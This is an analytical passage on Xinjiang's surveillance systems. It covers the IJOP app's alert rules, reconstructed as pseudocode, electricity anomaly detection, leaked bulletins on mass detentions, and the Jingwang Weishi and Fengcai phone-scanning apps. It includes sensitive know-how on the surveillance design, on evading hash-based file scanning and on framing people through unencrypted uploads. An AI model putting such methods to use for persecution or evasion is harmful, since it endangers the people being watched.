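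The 913 reply form appears to be the only page in the app that uses the word "terrorism". Partly for this reason, Human Rights Watch concluded that countering genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the system. This is a fair reading of the labels, though the police may have done their serious counter-terrorism work in another program. This app's criteria cover much more than violence. A woman whose husband was stopped on a visit to Xinjiang reported that police found WhatsApp on his phone, were told it came preinstalled, and asked for the phone's receipt. She sent one, but the authorities still took him to a camp soon afterwards.

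### Three rules written out

Written as code, some of these conditions are very short. The versions below are reconstructions from the alerts and menus, with invented names, because the originals are on the server. Here is the petrol station rule:

```
if buyer.id_number != car.owner.id_number:
    send_officer(buyer, "person and car do not match")
```

The app will nearly always be correct about whether a driver is the car's registered owner, but the rule misfires by treating a mismatch as suspicious. The developers evidently knew this. The officer's menu of explanations lists "borrowed", "bought/sold", "rental", "hired" and "other", and every named option is an ordinary reason to drive a car registered to someone else. The rule also misses any attacker who drives their own car.

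The rule for an identity card that has gone off-grid needs a time limit, which the app does not reveal:

```
if days_since_last_trace(id_card) > LIMIT:
    send_officer(id_card.holder, "ID card off-grid")
```

This time the menu of explanations includes school, hospital, a holiday and moving house, as well as "subjected to criminal detention" and "subjected to political education". The developers therefore expected the system to send officers looking for people whom the authorities had already locked up. The option "has left Xinjiang" suggested that the IJOP had no link to police systems elsewhere in China. These options likewise suggest gaps in its records of detainees inside Xinjiang, since officers would not need to report a detention that the system already had on record. The records may exist but arrive late.

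Together with other rules, the off-grid rule also makes it hard to avoid a phone search without drawing attention. Someone who fears a search might go back to a basic phone, but "stopped using a smartphone" is one of the 36 person types. Switching the phone off risks an off-grid alert, and getting a new number can produce an alert about the owner's relatives.

The alerts about relatives have a different weakness:

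```
for relative in relatives(person):
    if person.monitored_by_IJOP or person.has_new_phone_number:
        send_officer(relative, "problematic")
```

One of the twelve reasons for flagging someone is "People related to those who are monitored by the IJOP", so an officer may visit a person who has done nothing because a relative is monitored. The app does not show whether relatives become "monitored" themselves once an officer has investigated them. Suppose that they do, and that everyone has ten relatives on file. One monitored person then leads to ten visits, those ten lead to as many as a hundred more, and only the overlap between families slows the growth. If investigated relatives don't count as monitored, the visits stop at ten.

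### One alert from the meter to the form

The system can monitor a household's electricity use automatically only if it has a record of which meter belongs to which home, so it depends on officials collecting meter numbers on home visits. The app has a person type for people whose meter number is missing.

Suppose a family normally uses about 5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a day, and this rises to 15 while workmen renovate the kitchen. The system flags this as unusual and sends an officer a mission. The officer's screen shows who is concerned, the dates of the unusual consumption and the meter reading. The items that Human Rights Watch lists don't include the family's normal consumption, so the officer apparently can't tell from the screen how unusual the increase is.

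The officer visits the family and chooses an explanation from a menu: new household appliances, renovation, being a farmer, cutting or welding tools or other equipment with "no reasonable domestic use", no explanation, or "other". The tools matter because the police are looking for people making weapons. For the kitchen, the officer would choose "renovation".

The form also has a field where, according to Cure53, the officer can enter the meter's actual value if the alert was wrong. If the system recorded 150 kWh because of an extra zero, the officer reads the meter and types 15. This is rare evidence that the developers expected errors in the data. But the field corrects only bad readings. In the kitchen case, the suspicion is wrong even though the reading is correct, so the officer has to rely on the menu and their own judgement.

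Finally, the officer decides whether the police should investigate in depth, and gives a reason. The family can't see the alert or correct the entry. The officer can also select "no explanation", even if the family was out buying tiles and a nervous neighbour answered for them.

### How simple the system is

Human Rights Watch wrote that much of the IJOP "appears to function as simple conditional statements", of the form "if a, then b", and that it is unclear how much the central system uses big-data algorithms. Some alerts support the finding about if-then rules much more strongly than others.

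| Alert | Apparent condition | What the app leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Person and car do not match | The petrol buyer is not the registered owner | Very little |
| Relation abroad | Someone left three days, thirty days, half a year or a year ago | Who counts as a relation |
| Second-hand vehicle | The car has changed hands | How recently |
| Phone off-grid | The system has lost track of the phone | How long the silence must last |
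| Four associations | Contact or travel with a listed person | How much contact is enough, and who is on the lists |
| Matched person | A card, phone or face fits a record | Why the record exists, and how closely a face must fit |
| Abnormal electricity use | Consumption departs from normal | What normal is |

For the first three rows of the table, the inference to a simple rule is about as strong as it could be without access to the server. The lower rows also fit the form "if a, then b", but the difficulty is in working out what counts as "a". "Abnormal" has to mean abnormal compared with something, and the app contains no threshold or formula.

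The hidden calculation could still be simple. One standard test subtracts the household's average from the new reading and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much its use normally varies. For the flat, with an average of 5 kWh and a standard deviation of 1, the reading of 15 kWh during the renovation gives (15 − 5) / 1 = 10, and a rule might flag anything above 3. A farm that uses 30 kWh every day would score about zero. A fixed limit of 20 kWh would flag the farm but not the flat.

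The menu lists both "farmer" and "renovation", so the developers expected both sorts of household to be flagged. This suggests that the system compared homes with one another or ran more than one test, but it is weak evidence, because a farm's consumption also jumps when its irrigation pumps start. If the system does compare homes with one another, it may always flag somebody. A rule that flags the most unusual 1 per cent of 100,000 households produces 1,000 alerts, even in a month when no household has done anything wrong.

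Either test is simple enough to fit in one spreadsheet cell, so the hidden statistic is no proof of sophistication. But the company behind the IJOP was working on more ambitious methods. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Fighting Terrorism*, describe one from a CETC research institute and the special investigation team of the Xinjiang police. They assume that making knives and bombs, underground preaching and secret gatherings all disrupt a building's normal power use. Their method first looks for unusual patterns in consumption data, without any examples of guilty households. A second stage narrows the results using the behaviour of "key knowledgeable personnel", which probably means people the police were already watching. They deployed a prototype in Xinjiang and called its performance satisfactory.

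At least the second stage of the method is a learned model, which cannot be described as a line of if-then code. The model is also unlikely to have learned what the paper's title describes, because there were so few attacks to learn from that it would have had to rely on the police's existing suspects. A household that uses electricity the way those suspects do is not necessarily a household of terrorists. The police would also have trouble noticing the difference, because underground preaching is one of the things the method is supposed to find.

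CETC also has a patent on electricity data, *A method and device for abnormal detection of electricity consumption behavior* (China Academy of Electronics & Information Tech of CETC, 2021). It describes a process that reads customer names, meter numbers and addresses from the power company's databases, extracts features of their consumption, screens the records and tests the rest for anomalies. Alarms then appear on a map at the meter's address. The stated aim is to replace slow detection by people with automatic judgement. One of the inventors, Gu Hongjian, has the same name as one of the conference paper's authors. Human Rights Watch also cites a March 2017 article by researchers from CETC and the same police unit about predicting people's "socio-political threat level" from their electricity use. The article appeared eight months before the release of the app version that Human Rights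 Watch examined.

None of these documents connects the method to the IJOP's electricity alerts. The prototype may have fed into them, run beside them or ended with the project. The documents do show that someone involved knew how to build more than a simple calculation, so a lack of expertise is not a reason to assume the hidden part was simple. For electricity, the evidence shows only a rule with an unknown calculation inside it.

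The app would also have produced useful data for anyone who wanted to train a model later. Each electricity mission ends with an officer recording an explanation and deciding whether the police should look further into a household whose consumption is already on file. These records are labelled examples, but the labels show only what an official under pressure to find suspects thought on the day of the visit.

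## What happens after a flag: the officers who do the work

Some of the pressure on officials comes through the app. Human Rights Watch found a "leader supervision" screen, where superiors can follow lower-ranking officials' progress on their IJOP tasks, and a "my score" screen, which rates an official's progress. The organization does not report how the app calculates the score or what happens to officials with low ones. The app sends the officer's location with the forms, so a superior could also check whether someone who reported a visit had been near the house.

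### From an alert to a decision

Cadres, meaning employees of the Chinese state and party, do much of this work alongside the police. Since 2014, the authorities have sent 200,000 of them from government offices, state companies and public institutions to visit and watch residents. Human Rights Watch (2018) describes how the visits grew. From October 2016, about 110,000 officials visited families in southern Xinjiang every two months. In December 2017, the authorities sent more than a million cadres to live in people's homes for a week, and from early 2018 cadres had to stay for at least five days every two months. In Wensu County the minimum was eight days a month, and an official article described cadres arriving with their own bedding after a day at the office.

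During a stay, the cadres update the family's records, ask about religion and political views, and report "unusual situations", which can range from a dirty house to strong faith. They also teach Mandarin, lead the family in the national anthem and help plant seedlings. Cadres on the visiting teams learn to use the IJOP app, so the same person may enter the data that sets off an alert and later respond to it.

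Radio Free Asia's *Report documents extensive grassroots policing of Uyghurs in Xinjiang* summarises a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that pieced together the daily routine from leaked Urumqi police records and other documents. The party commission in charge of law and order manages the IJOP and sends alerts to the police and to neighbourhood committees, the lowest tier of party control. In each neighbourhood or village, committee officials, police and visiting cadres meet at least twice a day. At the "morning dispatch" they assign home visits, and at the "evening evaluation" they decide what to do about the results, including whom to send to a camp. An alert could therefore lead to a detention on the same day without a judge seeing the case.

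ASPI's main example is Anayit Abliz, an 18-year-old from Urumqi whom the authorities caught using a file-sharing app in 2017. They held him in a camp, and according to The Strategist, ASPI's own publication, his neighbourhood committee eventually "sentenced" him to three years in prison. Al Jazeera's *Xinjiang's 'architecture of repression' targets Muslim Uighurs* dates the sentence to November 2018 and adds that he had also used a VPN. While he was in detention, officials visited his family six times in one week and wrote reports on what they did each day.

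### One week in June 2017

Leaked party documents show what happened to much larger numbers of flagged people. In November 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the China Cables, which include four secret bulletins from June 2017 about the IJOP. James Mulvenon, an American specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents, found that the papers matched the official templates in every respect. The Chinese embassy in London called them "pure fabrication and fake news".

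The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June. In that week the platform gave local governments the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the camps, put 706 in criminal detention and placed 2,096 under preventive surveillance. They were "temporarily unable" to detain another 5,508. About two in three of the people flagged were in the camps or criminal detention by the end of the week. The outcomes add up to 419 fewer people than the total of 24,412, and the prefecture figures add up to 200 more.

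| Prefecture | Flagged | Sent to camps | Criminal detention | Share detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | none listed | 68% |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 542 | 92% |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 737 | 85 | 32% |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 79 | 58% |

The same platform supplied names to all four prefectures, but Hotan detained nearly three times as large a share of the people on its list as Kizilsu did. The grounds for flagging people may have been stronger in Hotan, and most of the missing outcomes are from Aksu and Kizilsu. Still, a gap this wide suggests that local officials' decisions mattered a great deal.

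The bulletin has no category for people whom officials checked and cleared. In Kashgar, all 16,354 names fall under the camps, surveillance or "temporarily unable". Officials may have had nothing against some people in the last group, but the obstacles the bulletin lists are mostly practical. Some people had moved away, some were using somebody else's papers, and some had died while others went on using their documents. The bulletin describes public officials and university students as "difficult to handle".

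The command that issued the bulletin also told the prefectures how to choose a punishment. Names came with tags, and officials had to match the measure to the tags' "harmful weights", on a scale from "prevention and control" to criminal detention. Extra tags raised a person's risk level, and so did belonging to a group whose members had them. This resembles a points system, but the bulletin does not list the weights. Officials also had to enter anyone they found unreliable into the platform, so a cadre's suspicion could later show up as data about that person.

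Four days later, the same command sent out *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017), about Zapya, a popular file-sharing app. The platform had counted 1,869,310 Uyghur users. Comparing them with other lists, such as those of unauthorised imams and relatives of people who had left the country, cut the number to 40,557, about 2 per cent. Local officials had to check these people "one by one" and report within three days. They had to put anyone they could not yet clear of suspicion in "concentrated training". *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) set the same deadline for reporting detentions from another list, which included 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account on one identity card at least three times.

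These three bulletins describe tags, counts and overlaps between lists, with a person making the final decision. A machine-learning model could have supplied some of the tags, but the procedure doesn't need one. This differs from the account Mulvenon gave ICIJ, in which the IJOP was a machine-learning system that substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgement.

### The reasons on the Aksu list

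Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a leaked spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture that names over 2,000 detainees. The spreadsheet is titled "List of IJOP Trainees" and has columns for the reason for each detention and the batch in which the IJOP picked the person out. Human Rights Watch concludes that the IJOP "apparently" flagged the people on the list, but gives no separate count of those it flagged. To check that the list was real, it showed the names to Uyghurs abroad, who recognised 18 of them as close relatives. It also rang a foreign number recorded beside the name of a woman it calls Ms T, and her sister answered.

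Ms T was in detention for "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from the same number in March 2017, and the list gives their length to the second. Most people were on the list because of whom they had talked to, travelled with, stayed with or were related to. Others were listed for going once to Kashgar and spending one night in Hotan in 2013, for not paying rent on land, for being "generally untrustworthy", or for being born after the 1980s.

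The authorities gave "terrorism" or "extremism" as the reason for about 10 per cent of the people on the list. Four in five of these were related to someone who had shared forbidden material or been detained by the police. Only about 40 people, or 2 per cent of the list, were on it for downloading or sharing such material themselves. The authorities did not accuse anyone in the group of committing or plotting violence.

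The list covers only people in detention, so it can't show how many flagged people officials let go. It does record what was enough to detain somebody. In one entry, the reason is that suspicion "cannot be eliminated", which is almost the wording of the Zapya order.

Officials used similar records to decide whom to release. Zenz's *The Karakax List* (2020) examines a document on 311 people from another county, all related to someone who had gone abroad and not come back. Some of them appear in more than one row, and these rows differ mainly in whether officials decided to release the person, though the evidence was the same.

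### Hours per flag

If half of the 200,000 cadres worked in the four southern prefectures and each could spend five hours a week on the IJOP, they would have had roughly 500,000 hours a week for checking. The true figure could be lower, because 200,000 is a running total since 2014, or higher, because the estimate leaves out the police and the neighbourhood committees.

If a quick check takes two officials two hours each, including travel and the form, checking all 24,412 flags would take about 98,000 hours, or a fifth of the time available. A proper inquiry would mean talking to relatives and employers, examining records and writing up a finding. If that took one person a 40-hour week, the total would be about 976,000 hours, nearly twice what the cadres had. They had enough time for about 20 hours per flag. On these assumptions, officials could briefly check everyone flagged but could not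 properly investigate most of them.

Producing names took much less effort. The Zapya list began with 1.87 million people who met a single condition, and somebody had to shorten it before local officials could use it. Gao Qi, the police chief of Ili prefecture, described a similar reduction in *高琪局长6月13日12时视频调度会上的讲话*, a 2018 speech to a video conference. He said the prefecture had screened 420,000 people born since 1980 and found that between 70,000 and 80,000 of them had two or more tags. His office sent 28,000 names to local police, who he said had since detained them all. Gao did not explain why the number was 28,000. It may have been limited by the number of camp places rather than the number of investigators.

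Follow-up was therefore the bottleneck, and the state's priorities help explain why. If a million cadres each spent five days in a family's home every two months, the visits took about 575,000 working days a week across Xinjiang. A 40-hour inquiry into each of the 24,412 flags would have taken about 122,000 working days. The government could have found the people to investigate its flags more carefully, but it also had cadres teach songs and sweep yards.

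The Zapya order required officials to detain anyone they couldn't clear, so the less time they had to investigate, the more people they would send to the camps. In most police work, by contrast, a case stalls when nobody has time to investigate it.

### Quotas, fear and belief

One explanation is that officials detained people to meet targets and protect themselves, so it hardly mattered whether a flag was right. An official who worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that the police had at first arrested people who spread terrorist videos or gave money to militants. Then every locality got a quota, "and so we began to arrest people randomly". The official listed drunkards, street fighters, and people who were lazy or argued with their neighbours. "We would arrest them and accuse them of being extremists." ICIJ also mentions later reports that police in some southern villages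 had orders to take away nearly 40 per cent of adults. Officials had reason to be afraid, because the authorities were also detaining cadres they thought disloyal, and those from ethnic minorities were most at risk.

Detentions could also begin without any flag. Gao told the conference about inspectors who had visited a young man in Kizilsu whose parents were both in detention. The young man stared at the officers' guns and demanded to know why his father had been sentenced. The prefecture's party secretary had him detained at once and held a video meeting that night. By nine the next morning, officials had detained 27 more people. Gao then told police in Ili to list, by the next day, any detainees' relatives they did not trust.

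But Gao's speech also suggests that quotas were not the whole explanation. Gao set no number and asked for the lists to see how many names there would be. Gao seems to have believed the danger was real, and told a story about a robbery suspect in 1997 who had also stared at his gun and later confessed to planning to grab it. Gao also complained that some places were detaining people for refusing to change their names and urged police chiefs to speak up about such excesses, which someone who cared only about the total would have had no reason to do.

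*The Xinjiang Police Files* (Zenz 2022), which draws on hacked police files that include speeches like Gao's, argues that leaders demanded mass detention out of "political paranoia", having come to see ordinary Uyghurs as dangerous. In the county with the fullest records, between 12.3 and 12.7 per cent of adults from ethnic minorities were in some form of detention. The two explanations are compatible, since fearful leaders and frightened subordinates could easily have made each other worse. The evidence for quotas is thinner, resting largely on one anonymous official and on reports about some villages. But the leaked documents do contain the three-day deadline and the order to detain in cases of doubt, which together could have led officers to detain people on weak signals without any quota.

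The best evidence that accuracy mattered little is the same official's account of later years. The IJOP kept sending tasks, but officials were tired and now rarely marked anyone as suspicious. When the system lost track of a villager, they went to the house and asked a leading question: you were working in the fields these last few days, weren't you? If the villager said yes, they entered that in the IJOP as the result of an investigation and reported that all was well. The official explained that there were too many checks to take each one seriously and still finish them.

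## Apps that search phones for listed files

Searching phones takes far fewer people than visiting homes because a program can do the searching. On 10 July 2017, the government of Tianshan District in Urumqi sent residents a message telling them to install Jingwang Weishi, according to Global Voices' *China's Xinjiang Residents Are Being Forced to Install Surveillance Apps* (2017). Officials also ordered workplaces and neighbourhood committees to post notices with a QR code for downloading it. Radio Free Asia's *Uyghurs in China Forced to Install Surveillance App* reports that police then stopped people in the street to check that they had it.

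The authorities promised that the app would "automatically detect" terrorist and illegal religious files, according to a translation quoted in Motherboard's *China Residents Forced To Install Surveillance App*. Anyone who kept such a file risked up to ten days in detention. The district's notice, quoted in *China Orders Xinjiang's Android Users to Install App That Deletes 'Terrorist' Content*, also promised that the app would "delete them automatically". But the same notice threatened people who declined to delete banned material, which suggests that the app does not delete files without asking, and the code confirms this.

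### How Jingwang Weishi searches

A team working for the Open Technology Fund took apart versions 1.2 and 1.3 of Jingwang Weishi, which circulated around September and October 2017. The analysts of the IJOP app had avoided its servers, but this team ran Jingwang Weishi and let it connect to its server. They paid cash for their equipment and removed the test phone's cameras, microphones and antennas. They kept the phone inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and destroyed everything afterwards.

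Each time someone opens the app, or returns to it from another program, it does the following:

1. It asks the server whether there is a newer version. If there is, the user has to update or quit. If not, the search begins.
2. On first use, it loads a list of MD5 hashes from the installer into a small database on the phone. It then asks the server for any hashes added since the latest date on the list.
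3. It reads the phone's model, number, and hardware and SIM card identifiers.
4. It goes through every folder in the phone's shared storage, which holds things like photos, music and downloads, and notes each file whose name has one of 19 endings. Most of these are for video and sound, such as MP4 and MP3. The rest are for pictures, web pages and text.
5. It computes the MD5 hash of each of these files, skipping any of ten bytes or less, and looks for it in the list.
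6. It writes the phone's identifiers to one text file and the details of any matches to another, then packs them into a ZIP file.
7. It shows the user the matched files, with a prompt to delete them, and uploads the ZIP file without encryption.

The app records the matches before it shows them to the user, so deleting a file at that point does not remove it from the record. The record includes each matching file's hash, name and size, but the file itself stays on the phone. The Open Technology Fund's own publicity was wrong about this. BuzzFeed News' *China Is Forcing People To Download An App* quotes its blog post as warning that the app would send away "every file stored on their device", but the technical report describes no such function.

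The app uploads the phone's identifiers even when the search finds nothing, so the server's operators get a record of every phone searched. They also get a code from the download link. In the link that the researchers examined, the code was 650102000000, and 650102 is the official number for Tianshan District. The operators could apparently use the code to see which district's link a person had used.

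The upload is not encrypted, so anyone on the same network could read or change it. The researchers warned that an attacker could frame somebody by adding a false match to the record. The app also does not check who made its updates, so an attacker could offer the user a malicious program in place of a new version.

### What an exact match can find

A text file containing only the word "hello" has the MD5 hash 5d41402abc4b2a76b9719d911017c592. Capitalizing the first letter changes the hash to 8b1a9953c4611296a827abf8c47804d7. A program can't tell from these hashes that the two files are nearly identical.

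Accidental matches are practically impossible. If a phone holds 10,000 files and the list has 73,000 entries, the chance that any unlisted file matches by coincidence is far below one in a trillion trillion.

But the app misses altered copies of listed files. Chat programs often compress pictures and videos when people send them, which changes the hash. Correcting a song's embedded title also changes its hash. To catch these copies, the police would have to obtain each one and add its hash, so a list of 50,000 hashes may represent far fewer works. Some technology companies use "perceptual" hashes, which stay similar when a picture is resized, but neither Jingwang Weishi nor Fengcai appears to do so.

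Jingwang Weishi checks only files whose names have one of 19 endings, so an MP3 renamed "sermon.xyz" would escape the search even though its hash stays the same. The list omits PDF, although the authorities had promised that the app would find e-books and electronic documents.

A match also can't show how the file got onto the phone. A chat program may have saved it automatically from a group conversation, or somebody else may have put it there. Rune Steenberg, an anthropologist who did research in Kashgar until 2016, told The Intercept that police could plant material on a phone and the owner would have no way to prove it.

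### The app at the border

Fengcai came to light when a reader told the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that travellers crossing from Kyrgyzstan into Xinjiang had to hand over their unlocked phones. A traveller gave a copy of the app to the newspaper and to Motherboard, Vice's technology site. A reporter from the newspaper then made the crossing and obtained the same app.

The border app's code contains the names "MobileHunter" and "CellHunter", and journalists also called it BXAQ. Those are the initials of Baixing Anquan, the app residents use to inform on one another, and Landasoft had a much larger program named BXAQ 1.9.0. The border app came from a different company, the partly state-owned Nanjing FiberHome StarrySky.

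Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “BXAQ” 03.2019* (2019), another ten-day audit for the Open Technology Fund, describes how an officer probably uses the app. The officer installs it and connects the phone to a police Wi-Fi network. Its single screen has three functions: scan, upload and uninstall. Uninstalling deletes the collected data and the Wi-Fi password from the phone, leaving only a small encrypted file with the date of the scan, perhaps so that the next officer can see when the phone was last searched.

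The app uploads its results to a local address, 192.168.43.1, that Android phones of that period normally used when sharing their internet connection. The police receiver may therefore have been another phone.

| | Jingwang Weishi | Fengcai |
|---|---|---|
| People searched | Residents of Urumqi | Travellers at a land border |
| Who installs it | The resident, or a police officer | A border officer |
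| How long it stays | Indefinitely | Until the officer removes it |
| What it takes | Phone identifiers and details of matched files | Contacts, calendar, text messages, call records, a list of installed apps, some account names |
| Where the data goes | A server on the public internet | A device nearby |

Fengcai collects much more data from visitors' phones than Jingwang Weishi does from residents'. Cure53 attributes this to an officer holding the phone, which means Fengcai does not depend on the owner's consent. Another likely reason is that police in Urumqi could already copy residents' messages and contacts with plug-in devices called "anti-terrorism swords", so they did not need Jingwang Weishi to do it.

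The two apps search for files in much the same way. A helper program in Fengcai computes the MD5 hash of every file in the phone's shared storage and checks it against an encrypted list. Each entry also gives the file's size. One entry that Cure53 reproduces is for a file of 135,510,055 bytes, probably a video.

### Turning hashes back into files

Researchers cannot reconstruct a file from its MD5 hash, so they can identify a listed file only by finding a copy, computing its hash and checking it against the list. Cure53 found no matching files during its audit.

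Other researchers had more success with VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for dozens of antivirus programs to check. It stores the files under their hashes. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, looked for the Fengcai hashes there, and a team from Ruhr University Bochum in Germany downloaded some of the files. Reporters found more copies elsewhere online. File sizes could help with this, since a video with exactly the right number of bytes is worth downloading and hashing.

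Ruhr University Bochum's *Operation Honey Bee* reports that the university's team identified more than 1,300 files. Together with other sources, the investigation recovered over 2,000 from a list of 73,315, or nearly 3 per cent. The university's statement exists in two English versions. *Operation Honey Bee* describes many of these files as "Islamic propaganda", while *Code in Chinese surveillance app analysed* (2019) uses "Islamist propaganda". The second term makes more sense because many of the files were clearly extremist, such as issues of the Islamic State's magazine *Rumiyah*.

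The list also included parts of the Quran, PDFs about the Dalai Lama and a song by the Japanese metal band Unholy Grave, whose work includes "Taiwan: Another China". Another entry was *The Syrian Jihad* by the terrorism scholar Charles Lister, who had briefed Chinese officials and knew of no objection to the book. He suspected that the authorities would distrust "anything with the word 'jihad' in the title".

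### One list in several programs

Lister's guess fits what Human Rights Watch found in 2023, when it analysed a list of about 50,000 files in the leaked Urumqi database. This copy gives each file's name as well as its hash, so the researchers could often tell what a file was without having it. The police had labelled the list's contents "violent and terrorist". It included beheadings by the Islamic State and Mexican drug cartels, but also Uyghur wedding songs, a documentary about the 1989 Tiananmen protests and Radio Free Asia broadcasts. It also included two episodes of *On the Road*, a popular Chinese travel programme, that mention the war in Syria. It seems unlikely that anyone who had watched them would list them as terrorist material, so the compilers may have searched titles for certain words, including the names of Syrian cities.

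Researchers have seen the list in three places. The Open Technology Fund gave Motherboard about 47,000 hashes from Jingwang Weishi. The Urumqi database held about 50,000 in March 2018, and the New York Times extracted 73,314 unique hashes from Fengcai in 2019. Human Rights Watch compared the lists and found that Fengcai's contained all but 29 of the files in the database's. It concluded that the police kept a master list and supplied it to both apps. The evidence is strong, because different companies made the apps and are unlikely to have chosen the same 50,000 files independently.

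Nearly everything on Jingwang Weishi's list is also on Fengcai's newer one, which has over 21,000 additional files, or nearly 30 per cent of its total. This is compatible with Motherboard's 2019 report that the two lists overlapped "somewhat, but not entirely" if the older list grew into the newer one. Adding that many files in about a year means adding almost 60 a day.

The checkpoint devices may have used the same list. A speaker on a podcast from The Intercept (2021) said the devices looked for "around 50,000 different markers" of Islamic or political activity and could find deleted files. The list is a similar length, but that could be a coincidence.

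Possessing one of these files could have severe consequences. In 2018, Human Rights Watch interviewed someone who had shared a cell with a 60-year-old man. The man had sent his daughter a recording of a religious teaching, and she had passed it on to a friend. He was serving six years and she had received three. It is unclear whether a search program found the recording, or the forbidden files that put some people on the Aksu list.

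### Eleven million searches

The Urumqi database also holds what appear to be Jingwang Weishi's search results. Human Rights Watch recognised them because their format exactly matched the one the Open Technology Fund's team had found in the app. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, the app ran nearly 11 million searches on 1.2 million phones. It found 11,000 matches on 1,400 phones, involving just over 1,000 different files. Human Rights Watch rounded some of its numbers to protect the source of the leak, so rates calculated from them are approximate.

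About one phone in 860 (0.12 per cent) had a listed file. The app found one match for every thousand searches. The average flagged phone had about eight matches, though the running total of 11,000 matches may count the same file again each time a search found it. Only about 2 per cent of the files on the master list turned up on any phone.

Urumqi has 3.5 million people, so the searches covered roughly one phone for every three residents. Many of the phones probably belonged to Han Chinese, because Uyghurs are a minority in the city. The government promoted the app to "all ethnic groups in the city" in a notice translated in the encyclopaedia article *Jingwang Weishi*.

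The low hit rate has several possible explanations. Residents knew about the searches and had time to delete anything risky, and police documents in the leaked database record that some switched to older phones. Others may have had altered copies of listed files that the app could not recognise, or very few people in Urumqi may have had listed files to begin with. The results are consistent with all of these explanations, so they don't show whether the app frightened people into deleting things.

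The checkpoint devices also found little. In one week of April 2018, police in the Qidaowan area of Urumqi, which has about 30,000 residents, used them to search 2,057 people and reported "No suspects". At Jingwang Weishi's rate, one would expect two or three of their phones to contain a listed file. Finding none would not be very surprising, and the police may have found files without regarding the owners as suspects.

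File matching was a minor source of names. The IJOP sent officials in southern Xinjiang 24,412 names in one week of June 2017, while Jingwang Weishi flagged 1,400 phones in Urumqi over nine months. The differences between the two places are too small to explain the gap.

Human Rights Watch sorted the matches in two ways, by file and by phone, with very different results.

| Type of content | Share of about 1,000 matched files | Share of 1,400 flagged phones |
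|---|---|---|
| Common religious material | 57% | 12% |
| Violent or gruesome | nearly 9% | nearly 42% |
| Calls for violence | 4% | 4% |
| Openly political | no figure given | 6% |
| Unidentified | 28% | 48% |

Suppose the police flag ten phones. Nine hold the same video of a cartel killing, and the tenth holds a reading of the Quran in 114 files, one for each chapter. Violent material then appears on 90 per cent of the phones, but 99 per cent of the distinct files are religious, because the video counts only once.

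In Urumqi, about 570 religious files, including readings of every chapter of the Quran, were found on only about 170 phones. About 90 violent files were found on nearly 600 phones, so each was on more than six phones on average. The percentages of phones with each type of material add up to 112 because some phones held more than one type.

The file count is better for judging what the police treated as terrorist material, and the phone count for judging whom the search caught. Human Rights Watch put the 57 per cent near the top of its findings. A defender of the police could quote the 42 per cent just as accurately, but violent material is a broad category that includes drug cartel videos, and many people watch or forward gruesome clips without belonging to any group.

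At least 4 per cent of the flagged phones contained calls for violence, which are closer to what a counter-terrorism search should look for. The share would be 52 per cent if every phone with an unidentified file also contained them. The range is wide because Human Rights Watch worked from file names and the police's own labels, and almost half the phones had files it couldn't identify.

The reporters got a different impression from the recovered border files, many of which were clearly extremist and some harmless. The difference may come from how each group got its sample. Human Rights Watch counted listed files that residents of Urumqi had on their phones, which would favour ordinary things such as Quran recordings. The reporters could only recover files that someone had uploaded to VirusTotal or left online. Security researchers collect and upload Islamic State propaganda, but few people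 would upload a recording of a Uyghur wedding song. Neither sample represents the whole list, and nobody outside the Chinese police seems to have a representative sample.

### Whether the searches were secret

Human Rights Watch wrote that Jingwang Weishi searched phones "surreptitiously". The word also describes how Fengcai was used at the border. Guards installed the app without telling travellers what it was looking for or that it was taking their information, according to The Guardian's *Surveillance app on tourists' phones*. Fengcai doesn't hide its icon, but the owner doesn't have the phone at the time.

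The Open Technology Fund's team saw Jingwang Weishi search only while it was open on the screen. Its code displays a message meaning "security check in progress" and a running count of files, then lists anything it has found. The government's notice called it "self-inspection software".

The app may have hidden from users that it sent records to others. Its file of standard messages includes a question about deleting "harmful information" but nothing about sending a record to anyone, though the code also contains messages that are not in that file. Police also misled people about the app's purpose. A Uyghur writer told BuzzFeed News that an officer at a petrol station took his wife's phone and installed an app, which she believes is Jingwang Weishi. The officer told her it would help police find her if she met any criminals.

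Another possibility is that the app changed. The researchers examined only two versions, and the search results extend into 2018. The app already asked for permission to start when the phone was switched on, but no code used it. A later version could have used that permission to search in the background, and users had to accept each update to keep using the app.

The results are weak evidence against the app having searched every time the phone started. They average about nine searches per phone in nine months, whereas a phone restarted once a week would have had nearly 40. One search a month looks more like an app that people opened only when they had to, or that an officer opened for them at a spot check. But a change of version partway through might not show in the average, especially if many people installed the app late or soon removed it.

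## What the central police databases compute

Data from phone searches, tips and officers' forms all ends up on servers, so any prediction these systems make would happen there. Kang describes the Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu province who want to petition Beijing over the seizure of their land. They have tried to make the trip about 20 times in a few years, and masked men have grabbed them, often before they left. The authorities receive data on the family's train tickets, hotel bookings, messages and calls. The Yangs' case fits Kang's definition of predictive policing, which is technology that analyses data to stop crimes, protests or attacks before they happen. But the police could stop the family without a forecast, by searching for who has bought a ticket to Beijing.

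Four quite different computations can pass for prediction. This is what each might produce about a petitioner like Yang:

| Operation | What the police would see | What the computer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Record linkage | This passenger is the man who sued the local police | The same identifier in both records |
| Rule-based alert | A listed petitioner has bought a ticket to Beijing | A list and a condition |
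| Score | This man has 60 points out of 100 | A set of factors and a weight for each |
| Learned prediction | This man has a 70 per cent chance of going to Beijing this month | Many past cases with known outcomes, and a model fitted to them |

Linkage and alerts report events that have already happened, such as a ticket purchase, but a score or a learned model can also rank people who have not bought a ticket.

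### Joining records on one number

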